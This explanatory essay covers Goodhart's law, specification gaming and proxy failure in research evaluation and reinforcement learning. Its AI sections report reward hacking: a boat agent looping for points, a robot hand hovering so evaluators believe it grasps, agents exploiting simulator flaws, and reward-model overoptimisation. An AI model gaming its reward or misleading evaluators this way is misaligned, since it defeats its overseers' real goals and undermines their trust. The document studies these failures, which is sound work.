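# Specification gaming and proxy optimisation, and whether they explain failures of research evaluation

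## What a proxy is and how research is evaluated

Specification gaming is behaviour that meets the literal terms of a task or measure but misses its purpose. AI researchers use the phrase for software agents, but economists, psychologists and management scholars described much the same behaviour in central banks, police departments and universities decades earlier. Research evaluation is the judging of papers, researchers, journals and institutions to allocate publication, jobs and money. Specification gaming matters here because much of this judging now relies on numbers.

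In 1902 the French authorities in Hanoi feared that rats travelling on ships and trains would bring bubonic plague from China. Rats already lived in the city's new sewers. The authorities offered a bounty on dead rats, but nobody wanted thousands of carcasses at city hall, so they asked rat catchers to bring in only the tails and paid about a cent for each. The historian Michael Vann recounts in Gilbert's *Interview with Michael G. Vann* (2018) that thousands of tails came in, but after about three months officials noticed live rats without tails just outside the city. They then found rat farms in the suburban villages and a black market that brought rats to Hanoi from all over northern Vietnam. In Franceschini's *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*, Vann adds that the farmers cut off the tails, collected the money and released the rats to breed.

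The *goal* is what the designer or institution wants, here fewer rats in Hanoi. The *proxy* is a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal, here the number of tails delivered. *Optimisation pressure* is how strongly reward, training or selection pushes the proxy up, so a ten-cent bounty would have created more pressure than a one-cent bounty. Cutting off a tail and releasing the rat was *specification gaming*, and it meant that a delivered tail was no longer evidence of a dead rat. The result is *proxy failure*, in which the goal falls or stops following the proxy as the proxy rises.

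Gaming is something people or programs do, whereas proxy failure is an outcome that can occur without any cheating. Oliver Braganza, a neuroscientist interviewed in the University of Bonn's *What do peacock's feathers have to do with test scores in education?* (2023), gives the example of the peacock. On one theory of its evolution, a large tail began as a useful sign of a healthy male. Peahens preferred larger tails, so tails grew over the generations, without any peacock intending to deceive, until the burden on the bird outweighed the mating advantage. Deliberate exploitation is only one of four ways a proxy can diverge from its goal. The others are selecting on a noisy measure, extreme values, and acting on something that only correlates with the goal.

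### Where the idea comes from

Goodhart's law, the claim that a measure becomes less reliable once it is a target, began as a remark about the money supply. In the early 1970s central banks could not set inflation directly, so many tried to control it by steering a monetary aggregate, a measure of the amount of money in the economy. Each tended to pick the aggregate that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships between aggregates and income had broken down. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, told a conference in Sydney that a statistical pattern of this kind "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". His paper, *Problems of monetary management* (1975), is about the British experience.

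The evidence was thin, as Goodhart has admitted. The oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 would have upset some of these relationships anyway. In the first-person account *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart writes that it seemed remarkable that the breakdown looked worst for exactly those aggregates that the banks had chosen as targets. He calls the law a "humorous, throwaway line" with no deeper analysis behind it. Chance also explains part of the pattern. A bank that picks the aggregate with the best record so far is picking one whose record is partly luck, so some disappointment would follow even if the bank never tried to control it.

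Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on the evaluation of social programmes, made a broader claim in the same decade. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, note that Campbell arguably has priority. Campbell's law is that the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure people will face to corrupt it and the more it will distort the activity it was supposed to monitor. Police clearance rates, the share of crimes that a force solves, illustrate both effects. A force under pressure over its rate can leave complaints unrecorded until it has solved them, which makes the statistic misleading. Prosecutors can also undermine justice by giving a burglar a lighter sentence for confessing to a string of old burglaries, perhaps including some that the burglar did not commit. Campbell took such cases seriously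 but conceded that they were mostly anecdotes.

In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2018) distinguishes the two laws, which are often treated as one. Campbell was concerned with participants who exploit a metric, and Goodhart with an inference that stops holding once the rules change. In *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* (1975), the management scholar Steven Kerr described a simpler problem, that organisations often reward one kind of behaviour while hoping for another. One of Kerr's examples was universities, which hope for good teaching but reward professors almost entirely for research and publication. Such rewards are misdirected from the start, so nothing has to break down over time for them to fail.

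The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, not Goodhart, wrote the sentence that most people now quote as Goodhart's law, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a ...". It appears in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), which is about the audit of British universities. Strathern was referring to examination results, according to FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, an entry in an open-science glossary, and was following a 1996 essay on accountability by Keith Hoskin, according to McIntyre (2000). Strathern's wording is catchier than Goodhart's and much stronger, since Goodhart described only a tendency. Read literally, it makes every target a bad measure, which is too strong. Braganza, who researches proxy failure, holds that pressure pushes a measure away from its goal without necessarily making it useless. Evidence is needed to judge how far this goes in a given case.

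*Specification gaming* (2020), an article by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind, gives the standard definition of the term in AI: behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one of their examples, a simulated robot arm was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and its designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. Lifting and placing a block is hard, so the arm earned the reward by flipping the red block upside down, which put the bottom face on top. Krakovna and colleagues attribute the failure to the reward rather than the learning algorithm, which worked as designed. They compare the arm to a student who copies a classmate's homework. A researcher who splits one study into three papers because the university counts papers is in a similar position. When an AI system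 gets a high reward or score in an unintended way, the usual name is *reward hacking*.

### How research is evaluated

A scientist who finishes a study writes it up as a paper and submits it to a journal or, in computer science, often to a conference. In peer review, an editor sends the paper to a few specialists, usually anonymous and unpaid, who criticise it and recommend acceptance, revision or rejection. The editor then makes the decision. Reviewers read the paper but rarely repeat the experiment or rerun the analysis. Grant panels judge proposed research in a similar way. A funding agency gathers specialists to score proposals, ranks them largely by those scores, and pays for the ones near the top until the money runs out.

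Both methods require somebody to read the research, but the other common measures are counts of papers or citations. A publication count is the number of papers that a person, department or country has produced in some period. A citation count is the number of later papers that list a given paper among their references. Scientists cite work they build on, but they also cite work to attack it. The Nobel laureate Randy Schekman has pointed out that a paper may collect citations because it is good, or because it is eye-catching, provocative or wrong.

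The *h-index*, which the physicist Jorge Hirsch proposed in 2005, combines the two counts. If a researcher's papers are ranked from most to least cited, and c(k) is the number of citations to the k-th paper, the h-index is the largest k for which c(k) is at least k. A researcher whose eight papers have 48, 21, 12, 7, 6, 5, 2 and 0 citations has an h-index of 5, because the fifth paper has at least five citations but the sixth has fewer than six. The index would still be 5 if the first paper had 4,800 citations instead of 48. One more citation to the sixth paper would raise it to 6, and the researcher could supply that citation in their next article.

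The *journal impact factor* measures journals. It is the number of citations that a journal's items from the previous two years receive in a given year, divided by the number of citable items, meaning research articles and reviews, that the journal published in those two years. Suppose that a journal published 110 citable items in 2023 and 90 in 2024, and that during 2025 its output from those two years drew 700 citations. Then its impact factor for 2025 is

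700 / (110 + 90) = 3.5.

Editorials and letters do not count as citable items, but the numerator includes citations to them. If 60 of the 700 citations were to editorials and letters, the articles and reviews alone would give only 640 / 200 = 3.2. The impact factor is also an average, and citations are heavily concentrated in a few papers. If one popular review had drawn 300 of the 700, the impact factor without it would be about 2.0. A hiring committee that judges a particular paper by the impact factor is therefore using the journal's average as a proxy for the paper's citations, and the paper's citations as a proxy for its quality.

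*Performance-based funding* is public money divided among universities according to measured or judged research output. Britain has run national assessments for this purpose since 1986. These rely mainly on panels of academics who grade a selection of each department's work, and a formula then converts the grades into funding. Other governments have put publication or citation counts directly into their funding formulas.

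| Method | Who uses it | For what decision |
|---|---|---|
| Peer review | Journal editors, conference organisers | Which papers to publish |
| Grant panels | Public agencies, charities | Which proposals to fund |
| Publication counts | Universities, ministries | Jobs, promotions, bonuses, shares of public money |
| Citation counts | Award committees, compilers of rankings | Prizes, the rank of a department or university |
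| h-index | Hiring and promotion committees | How to compare candidates |
| Journal impact factor | Librarians, authors, hiring committees | Which journals to buy, where to submit, how to rate a list of papers |
| Performance-based funding | Governments | How to divide research money among universities |

Karandikar, who chairs India's National Statistical Commission, argues in *Excessive use, ill use and misuse of Bibliometrics* (2026) that bibliometric indices have no statistical basis and that decision makers should give them much less weight than the judgement of well-chosen experts. Mathematicians and statisticians have been questioning the validity of these indices for some thirty years, during which their use has grown.

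Institutions have sensible reasons for using metrics. The most obvious is that they save time. A department with 200 applicants who each list ten papers would have to read 2,000 papers to judge them on content, while an assistant can look up 200 h-indices in an afternoon. Metrics also seem to let people compare candidates whose work they cannot assess. A dean trained in chemistry cannot assess a proof in number theory but can see that one candidate has more citations than another, though this comparison misleads across fields because mathematicians publish and cite relatively little. A third reason is distrust of patronage. Where a senior professor decides appointments, that professor's students and friends tend to do well, and a published rule gives everyone else something to appeal to. The historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials turn to quantification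 largely when outsiders doubt their personal judgement. Anyone who wants to replace metrics with expert opinion has to explain how to keep that favouritism from returning.

### A five-part test

It is easy to tell a Goodhart story about almost any institution that uses a number. Five conditions have to hold before proxy optimisation counts as the explanation of a failure:

1. One can state the goal and the proxy separately.
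2. Reward or selection depends on the proxy.
3. The proxy rises after the pressure begins.
4. An independent measure shows the goal falling, or ceasing to follow the proxy.
5. The evidence rules out rival causes.

People do dispute the first condition, although it looks trivial. Around 1970 a school programme in Texarkana, in the United States, hired contractors to tutor struggling pupils and paid them according to the pupils' gains on an achievement test. The contractors taught the answers to items on the final test, and defended this by saying that the agreed goal was a higher score on that test. If that had been true, there would have been no failure. Manheim adds that a goal can be incoherent, as when committee members want incompatible things and settle on a metric to avoid arguing. A research funder that wants both safe and startling results may have such a goal, and then no one can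 say whether its metric tracks the goal.

The second condition is met only if somebody's job, money or publication depends on the number; a general atmosphere of competition is not enough. The third requires a comparison, either of before and after or of places with more and less pressure.

The fourth is usually the hardest to meet. An independent measure is an estimate of the goal that nobody was optimising. In Texarkana, an outside evaluator provided one. In science, it might be an attempt to repeat published experiments, or a fresh reading by experts who do not know how the work scored the first time. Such measures are imperfect but useful, though each would probably deteriorate if universities began to pay for good results on it.

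The fifth condition concerns rival causes, which are common in research. The number of papers can grow because there are more scientists or a database has started to index more journals. Unreliable results can come from poor statistical training that predates any bonus scheme. The best way to guard against rival causes is to use a comparison group that had the same trends but not the same reward.

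A case that meets only the first three conditions shows that people respond to incentives, which hardly anyone doubts, but it does not show damage. Suppose a university starts paying its staff a bonus for each paper, and output rises from 400 papers a year to 600. The staff may have written up sound results that they had left unpublished, in which case the bonus worked. They may have split the same studies into more papers without adding to knowledge. Or they may have rushed and published more mistakes. The count is 600 in all three cases, so telling them apart requires other evidence.

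Even the Hanoi case only partly passes the test. The tailless rats were independent evidence that the proxy no longer tracked the goal. But the file Vann found in the colonial archives records how many rats were killed, from a few hundred a day in April 1902 to over 20,000 on the peak day, not how many were left alive. Ships and trains could also bring in new rats. We cannot tell from those records whether the bounty left the city with more rats than it would otherwise have had.

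## Why maximising a proxy can reduce the goal

A proxy worth using starts out with some connection to its goal. Manheim and Garrabrant describe four mechanisms that weaken this connection when somebody selects on the proxy or acts on it. The mechanisms often occur together. Manheim and Garrabrant's examples come from school tests, wind speeds and colonial India, but each mechanism has a counterpart in research evaluation.

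### Four mechanisms

Suppose a committee scores job applicants, and each score is the applicant's true quality plus noise. Quality and noise are independent, and both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. An applicant who scores 2 is probably both good and lucky. Since quality and luck vary equally, each contributes half of the score on average, and the applicant's expected quality is 1. In general,

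expected quality = score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise).

With a noise variance of 3, the same score would give an expected quality of only 0.5.

This is the *regressional effect*, in which anyone who selects on a noisy measure also selects for noise. It affects every inexact measure, but it is the mildest of the four. An applicant who scores 4 has an expected quality of 2, so a stricter cut-off still selects better applicants, though they are not as good as their scores suggest. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents that are part of the world they reason about, treats this as the easiest effect to correct, because one can use Bayes' rule to calculate how far to shrink each score towards the average. Shrinking changes the ranking when some scores are noisier than others. An applicant who scores 2.5 based on a single paper, with a noise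 variance of 4, has an expected quality of 0.5 and should rank below the applicant who scored 2 with a noise variance of 1, whose expected quality is 1.

The reassuring part of this result depends on the bell curve. Suppose instead that scores are exact, except that the database credits one applicant in a thousand with a namesake's papers, which adds 10 to the score. With a cut-off of 2, most applicants who pass are good, and their average quality is about 2.3. With a cut-off of 8, almost everyone who passes has a namesake, and their average quality is about 0.06, little better than if the committee had hired at random.

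Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version. An error is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so a large error remains a likely reason for passing even a very high cut-off. If the error is independent of quality and its tail is regular and sufficiently heavier than that of quality, then as the cut-off rises, the expected quality of those selected tends to the population average, which is what random selection would give. If the error has a light enough tail and quality has no upper limit, expected quality instead grows without limit. For errors that follow a power law with a heavier tail than that of quality, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) derives a negative correlation between score and quality among the top scores.

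Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues think real cases violate it. They construct an example in which the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality, but affects only middling candidates. The top scores then go to middling candidates, however high the cut-off.

The lottery result depends on how the tail of the error compares with the tail of the goal, so very unequal citation counts alone don't show that it applies to them. The value of research may be very unequal too. If a few papers are worth thousands of others, an enormous citation count can still be good evidence of a paper's value.

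The *extremal effect* occurs when selection pushes the proxy beyond the range in which anyone had checked it against the goal. Suppose the value of a researcher's yearly output is p − p²/20, where p is the number of papers. The value peaks at 5 with ten papers and falls back to zero with twenty. An administrator who had seen only researchers with one, two or three papers, whose output is worth 0.95, 1.8 and 2.55, would conclude that each further paper adds about 0.8. Here the administrator's model is too simple, but in other cases the process itself changes. Somebody who publishes 73 papers a year, one every five days, probably does not write them the way a colleague who publishes four does.

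The *causal effect* occurs when someone acts on something that merely correlates with the goal. Well-read authors tend to write good papers and also to cite a lot. If a journal demands sixty references, authors will add references without reading more, and a long list will no longer indicate a well-read author. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes the same problem in AI systems that score written answers. Informative answers tend to be long, so the scoring system may learn to favour length, and selecting answers by score then produces longer answers that are no better. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this can happen even if someone understood the original relationship perfectly, because the intervention changes it.

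The *adversarial effect* involves other people with their own aims. Often the reward creates the problem, as with the rat tails in Hanoi. If a university begins to pay for citations, two of its researchers may agree to cite each other. People can also exploit a measure that nobody pays them to raise. If a company knows that a health agency favours the drug with the most published trials, it can publish each favourable trial twice.

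### Effort moves away from unmeasured work

Even a proxy that measures its own quantity perfectly can also do harm if it covers only part of what matters and people have limited time. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom asked why so many employers pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output. In their model, an employee divides effort among several tasks, and the wage can depend on noisy signals of that effort. The burden on the employee depends on total effort, so more work on one task makes further work on the others harder to bear. A bonus for one task therefore makes the employee work harder but also draws attention away from the other tasks.

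When the employer cannot measure one of the tasks, the best contract may be a fixed wage with no bonus. More generally, the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the incentives should be for tasks that compete with it. Holmstrom and Milgrom had in mind a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, which critics feared would crowd out curiosity and writing. A biologist who earns a bonus per paper has a similar reason not to repeat an experiment, since the repeat takes a month and adds no paper. A fixed salary solves this only if staff still do some of each task without a bonus, as most academics seem to.

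Under the model, an employer can also give the easily measured tasks to one person, with strong incentives, and the rest to someone else. For example, a research institute might pay its sequencing laboratory per sample and pay a fixed salary to the scientists who interpret the sequences. An employer can also weaken the reward for the competing task. If a funder reads only five papers per applicant, applicants have much less reason to write more than five.

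### What happens to the features a proxy omits

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask what happens when an optimiser pursues an incomplete target as far as it can. They describe the state of the world by a list of numbers, one for each feature that people care about. More of any feature is better, and each has a minimum value. All the features draw on limited resources, which forces trade-offs between them. The designer cannot write down the whole goal, so they specify a proxy that depends on only some of the features.

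If the optimiser settles on a state in which the proxy is as high as it can be, every omitted feature is at its minimum there. The proof is short:

1. Suppose the optimiser has settled on a state in which an omitted feature, say the significance of papers, is still above its minimum.
2. Lower significance slightly. The proxy stays the same, because it does not depend on significance.
3. The cost falls, because significance costs something. This frees part of the budget.
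4. Spend the freed budget on a measured feature, say the number of papers. The proxy rises.
5. The original state therefore did not have the highest possible proxy, so the optimiser could not have settled there.

The argument holds only if people can turn the freed resources into more of the measured feature, which is easier with working hours than with a telescope. The result may also be harmless. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write that the final state "may not even be suboptimal", for example when the omitted features matter very little.

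Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), a philosophical study of this model, gives an example with two features, happiness and beauty. It works equally well if x is the number of papers that a department publishes and y is their significance, each on a suitable scale. The goal is x + y. Neither feature can fall below 0, and the department can afford any combination for which

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20.

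The best state within the budget of 20 has x and y both at about 3.32, which gives a goal value of about 6.64. Suppose the university rewards only x. A department that starts at (3, 3) is using 8 + 8 = 16 of its budget and could respond as follows.

| Step | Papers (x) | Significance (y) | Goal (x + y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Spend the spare budget on papers | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
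| Give up one unit of significance | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Give up a second unit | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| Give up the last unit | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The goal rises at first because the department starts with unused budget. After that, it can publish more only by giving up significance, and each unit of significance it gives up adds fewer papers, from 0.42 units for the first to 0.08 for the last.

A department that starts at (2, 2) has a goal value of 4. It ends in the same corner, where the goal is about 4.25, slightly higher than at the start. If it raises x to 4 before it gives up any significance, the goal reaches 6 and only then starts to fall, so the department would have done much better to stop at that point.

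### When is the end worse than the start?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a condition under which maximising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes the goal below any given level, provided that an omitted feature can fall far enough. The condition, which Neth calls *Compactness*, is that for any level of the goal, the states that are within budget and at or above that level form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction either exceeds the budget or lowers the goal below that level. The condition can hold when each feature brings diminishing returns.

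One of Neth's two objections is that the theorem depends heavily on its proviso. The department at (2, 2) satisfies Compactness and still ends up better off, because significance cannot go below 0. Real features often have a minimum like this. For example, editors reject papers that are bad enough. The theorem therefore does not establish whether the goal will fall in a particular case.

The other objection is that Compactness excludes any goal with a limit to how bad things can get. If nothing can be worse than −100, every state within budget is at or above −100. The set of these states is unbounded, because the budget condition ignores the features' minimums and lower values always cost less, so it is not compact. Yet one could map x + y onto a scale from 0 to 1 without changing the ranking of states. The department would end in the same corner, and that outcome would be just as bad. Compactness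 covers the original goal but excludes the mapped version, so it does not identify what causes the failure.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) considers bounded goals and proxies that include the right features but weight them wrongly. Maximising such a proxy can reduce the goal to a given level exactly when the goal is that low in at least one of the states where an optimiser could end up. For the department, the worst of these states are the two corners, worth 4.25 each, so wrong weights alone cannot reduce the goal below 4.25.

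In place of Compactness, Neth proposes two conditions. *Minimal Balance* holds if, in every feasible state that maximises the goal, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum. Maximising the proxy drives all omitted features to their minimums, so under this condition it cannot lead to the best state. The condition is easy to accept for research, where hardly anyone thinks that the ideal department publishes papers of no significance. But it doesn't imply that maximising the proxy reduces the goal, since it also holds for the department at (2, 2), which gained from the proxy.

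When *Actual Balance* holds, maximising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than if they had done nothing. It holds if some omitted feature starts above its minimum and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the starting state. In the department example, the best state without significance is worth 4.25. The condition therefore holds if the department starts at (3, 3), which is worth 6, but not if it starts at (2, 2), which is worth 4.

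Neth finds Actual Balance plausible for the world at large because things are already somewhat well-rounded. Whether it holds for research probably varies by department. A department whose staff regularly publish careful work resembles (3, 3). One where half the staff have published nothing for a decade may be closer to (2, 2), and a crude count of papers could help there.

The proof has a serious limitation: it describes only the state in which the optimiser eventually settles, not how it gets there or how long that takes. The goal may fall at once, or it may rise for fifty years first. Neth accepts this and regards the long-run results as a first step. The model also leaves out uncertainty, strategic behaviour and outside events, any of which could keep a department from ever reaching that state.

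Neth defines the *ideal proxy loss* as the best attainable goal minus the goal where the proxy is highest. For the department, this is 6.64 − 4.25, or about 2.4. If measuring and pursuing the true goal, perhaps by having experts read every paper, would cost less than 2.4, the university should do that. If it would cost more, the bad proxy is the better option. Compared with the starting point, maximising the proxy lowers the goal by 1.75 from (3, 3) and raises it by 0.25 from (2, 2).

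### Proposed remedies

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest holding fixed the features that the proxy omits, or changing the proxy as circumstances change. Their strongest result combines the two. At each step, the optimiser may trade only between the feature that currently adds most to the goal per unit of resources and the one that adds least, with all other features held fixed. Under their assumptions, this leads to the best attainable state. Neth replies that this method requires measuring every feature and knowing how much each matters at every step. A university that knew this much could reward the goal directly.

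Using several proxies at once helps somewhat, though all of them may omit the same hard-to-measure feature. Neth also considers a reply from decision theory that people need only have consistent preferences, since anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms is already maximising some utility function. But consistency is a weak requirement, because even a department that cares only about its paper count meets it.

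Neth proposes a more modest approach called "chill optimization", in which people pursue the best proxy they have until things seem to be getting worse overall, then look for a better one. They need to know only whether the goal is rising or falling, not by how much. Even that is hard to tell in science, because unreliable findings may take ten years to come to light, and by then a funding cut or a change in the field could explain the decline equally well.

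### Proxies that are safe at any pressure

It would be simpler to find a proxy that never needs watching. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, studied whether one exists. Their setting is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, and J(π) is the reward that policy π collects on average. A proxy and a goal are *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ such that

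J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_goal(π) > J_goal(π′).

If no such pair exists they are *unhackable*, and raising the proxy can never lower the goal.

The paper's example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If the owner values the rooms equally, rewarding the robot for only the attic and bedroom is safe. Rewarding it for only the attic is unsafe, because a clean attic then outranks a clean bedroom and kitchen together. Rewarding it for the number of rooms cleaned is safe if the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the count ranks the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5 together) above the kitchen alone. Counting papers has the same weakness, because it ranks two papers above a single paper that is worth more than both combined.

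Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite list of policies, there is an unhackable proxy that neither rewards all policies equally nor ranks them exactly as the goal does. No such proxy exists if the program may also randomise, because it can then shift its behaviour by arbitrarily small amounts. Average reward is linear in how often the program takes each action, and when two linear functions point in even slightly different directions, some small shift raises one and lowers the other. The same problem arises among policies that already score well on the proxy, since small shifts are still possible among them.

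Scientists can also shift their time in small amounts, so presumably nearly every research metric is hackable in this sense. But a metric counts as hackable even if it and the goal disagree only about which of two policies is better, and nobody would ever adopt either one. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, and that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". A later definition, in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), counts a policy as reward hacking only if it was optimised for the proxy and does worse on the goal than some base policy, such as typical human driving. Like Actual Balance, this definition compares the outcome with what people had before.

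### When to stop

If almost no proxy is safe at every pressure, it matters how much pressure is too much. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) give a geometric account in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. The possible policies fill a polytope, a solid with flat faces and corners, and the proxy and the goal are two directions in that space. If the angle between them is less than 90 degrees, an optimiser that starts inside the solid and moves in the proxy's direction also gains on the goal until it hits a face. It can still raise the proxy by sliding along the face, but this new direction may lead away from the goal. Each further face turns the path again. The department at (3, 3) followed a similar path, with a curved boundary instead of flat faces. It headed straight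 for more papers until it reached the limit of its budget, then slid along that limit into the corner.

Karwowski and colleagues ran experiments on small artificial environments with randomly drawn goals and proxies. As they optimised the proxy harder, performance on the goal rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. This share depends on how they drew the environments, so it is weak evidence about universities, but it shows that a later fall is far from inevitable even when the proxy is fully maximised.

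The same geometry yields a stopping rule. Suppose the designer knows that the angle between proxy and goal is at most θ. The optimiser should stop once

gain in the proxy / distance moved < sin θ × length of the proxy's reward vector.

With θ at 30 degrees, for instance, it stops when each unit of movement brings less than half the gain that it would bring in the proxy's own direction. Beyond that point, at least one goal within the permitted angle would fall. For the department, the angle is 45 degrees and the threshold is about 0.71. Once it reaches its budget limit, each unit of movement along that limit brings only 0.55 units of papers, so it should stop there, with a goal of 6.58. The department that began at (2, 2) would stop with a goal of 6 instead of carrying on to 4.25.

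The rule prevented every fall in the experiments, but its caution lost on average between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. If the true angle is larger than θ, the protection may fail completely. To estimate the angle, somebody has to assess the goal itself in at least some cases, for example through expert judgement. A university would need a similar independent measure to know when to stop rewarding paper counts.

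*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. In its model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises an imperfect proxy causes a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the goal. But if the agent's capabilities are limited enough, some proxy still improves on the present, however little information is available. The paper calls this "Goldilocks' Law".

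None of these theorems shows that people have already pushed any real proxy too far. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states that the four mechanisms do not imply that every proxy becomes harmful, or that stronger optimisation always hurts. To apply the theory to a real university, one would need to know three things that the publication count cannot show: where the university started, how far significance and reliability can fall before editors or colleagues object, and how far its staff have already moved.

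## Game-playing agents and learned reward models

In a computer game or a simulation, researchers can usually observe the goal as well as the proxy, and they decide how strongly to optimise the proxy. Universities rarely have either advantage, so the clearest examples of proxy failure come from AI.

### Two early cases

In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, most players try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress. The AI company OpenAI trained an agent using the score as its reward, assuming that a high score would mean a good race. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei report in *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) that the boat instead turned in a large circle in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way,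 yet it scored on average 20% higher than human players. Anyone who saw only the score would have concluded that the agent raced better than humans, and would have had to watch the boat to see that it was not racing.

Krakovna and colleagues later described the points as a shaping reward, which designers add for steps towards the goal, but OpenAI had described them as the game's own score. That score probably works well enough for human players, who want to win the race anyway.

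An obvious remedy is to have people judge the behaviour directly, which OpenAI and DeepMind tried the following year. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes the method. A person watches two short clips of the agent and picks the one closer to the goal. A program finds a reward function that best explains these choices, and the agent trains on that reward. The person then compares new clips, mostly ones where the program is least certain. About 900 such judgements, less than an hour of human work, were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

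The method failed with a simulated robot hand trained to grasp objects. The evaluators saw the scene from a single camera, and the hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be holding the object. The goal was a firm grasp, and the proxy was a person's opinion of a flat picture. Training reinforced whatever movements the evaluators preferred, so the behaviour required no intention to deceive. OpenAI does not say how the team noticed the problem, though a second camera angle would have been enough to reveal it. The team fixed it by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

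### Flawed scoring and flawed environments

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 such anecdotes from the work of over 100 researchers. It lists the boat and the hand as cases of flawed scoring, in which the agent follows the rules but the rules reward the wrong thing. In other cases the reward is reasonable but the environment has a flaw that the agent can exploit. One team trained agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated playground and rewarded the hiders for staying hidden, which was what the team wanted. The first version of the playground had no edges, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever. After the team enclosed the playground, the hiders learned to push ramps out through its walls, and the seekers learned to surf on boxes, which the team had not meant the physics simulator to allow.

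The distinction is useful because it suggests whether to repair the reward or the environment. But Dharna and colleagues concede that it is fuzzy, as one of their own cases shows. Agents being trained to fight small battles in the game StarCraft II learned to leave the area in which they had control, because the game's built-in program then took over and fought rather well for them. The researchers changed the boundary of the area, so the catalogue lists this as an environmental flaw. If they had penalised the agents for leaving, it would have counted as flawed scoring. The boat case is similar, since the score might have worked if the targets had not reappeared. In research evaluation, a bonus that pays the same for a trivial paper as for an important one is flawed scoring, while a database that credits people with their namesakes' papers is closer to a flawed environment.

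A collection of surprising cases cannot show how common specification gaming is, and the term is easy to apply too freely. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave language models a text version of a small boat race. The agent observes one reward, while a second, hidden reward measures what the designers want. GPT-5-mini got stuck stepping on and off a single tile, which resembles the lagoon example. But its observed reward was 9.43, against 24.07 for a model that completed laps. The looping model also did worse on the hidden reward, so it was playing badly rather than gaming the proxy. The training results are more relevant, because the gap between the two rewards widened when Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models directly on the observed reward.

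### Measuring the rise and fall

Developers of chatbots cannot ask a person to judge every answer during training. They therefore train a *reward model*, a neural network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer and gives each answer a score, and then optimise the chatbot for that score. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI wanted to know how far one can push such a score before the answers get worse. Having people judge the answers at every stage would have been too expensive, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* they replaced the people with another model:

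1. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) stands in for human judgement. Its score is the goal.
2. The gold model labels 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the answer that it scores higher.
3. Smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, learn from these labels. They are the proxies.
4. The researchers optimise a language model against one proxy and track both scores.

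The researchers optimised the proxy score in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, the language model writes n answers to a question and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning instead changes the model so that it becomes more likely to write high-scoring answers.

To measure how far optimisation had gone, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised model π and the starting model π₀. It is the average of

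log(π(y) / π₀(y))

over the answers y that the optimised model gives, and it is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-n sampling it equals log n − (n − 1)/n. The curves use its square root, d = √KL. With the gold score set to average 0 for the starting model, the following formulas fitted the results:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the early gain and β describes how quickly it erodes. Both depend on the proxy and the method. Setting the slope to zero shows that, for best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). Suppose, for illustration, that α = 1 and β = 0.25.

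| Answers to choose from (n) | KL | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

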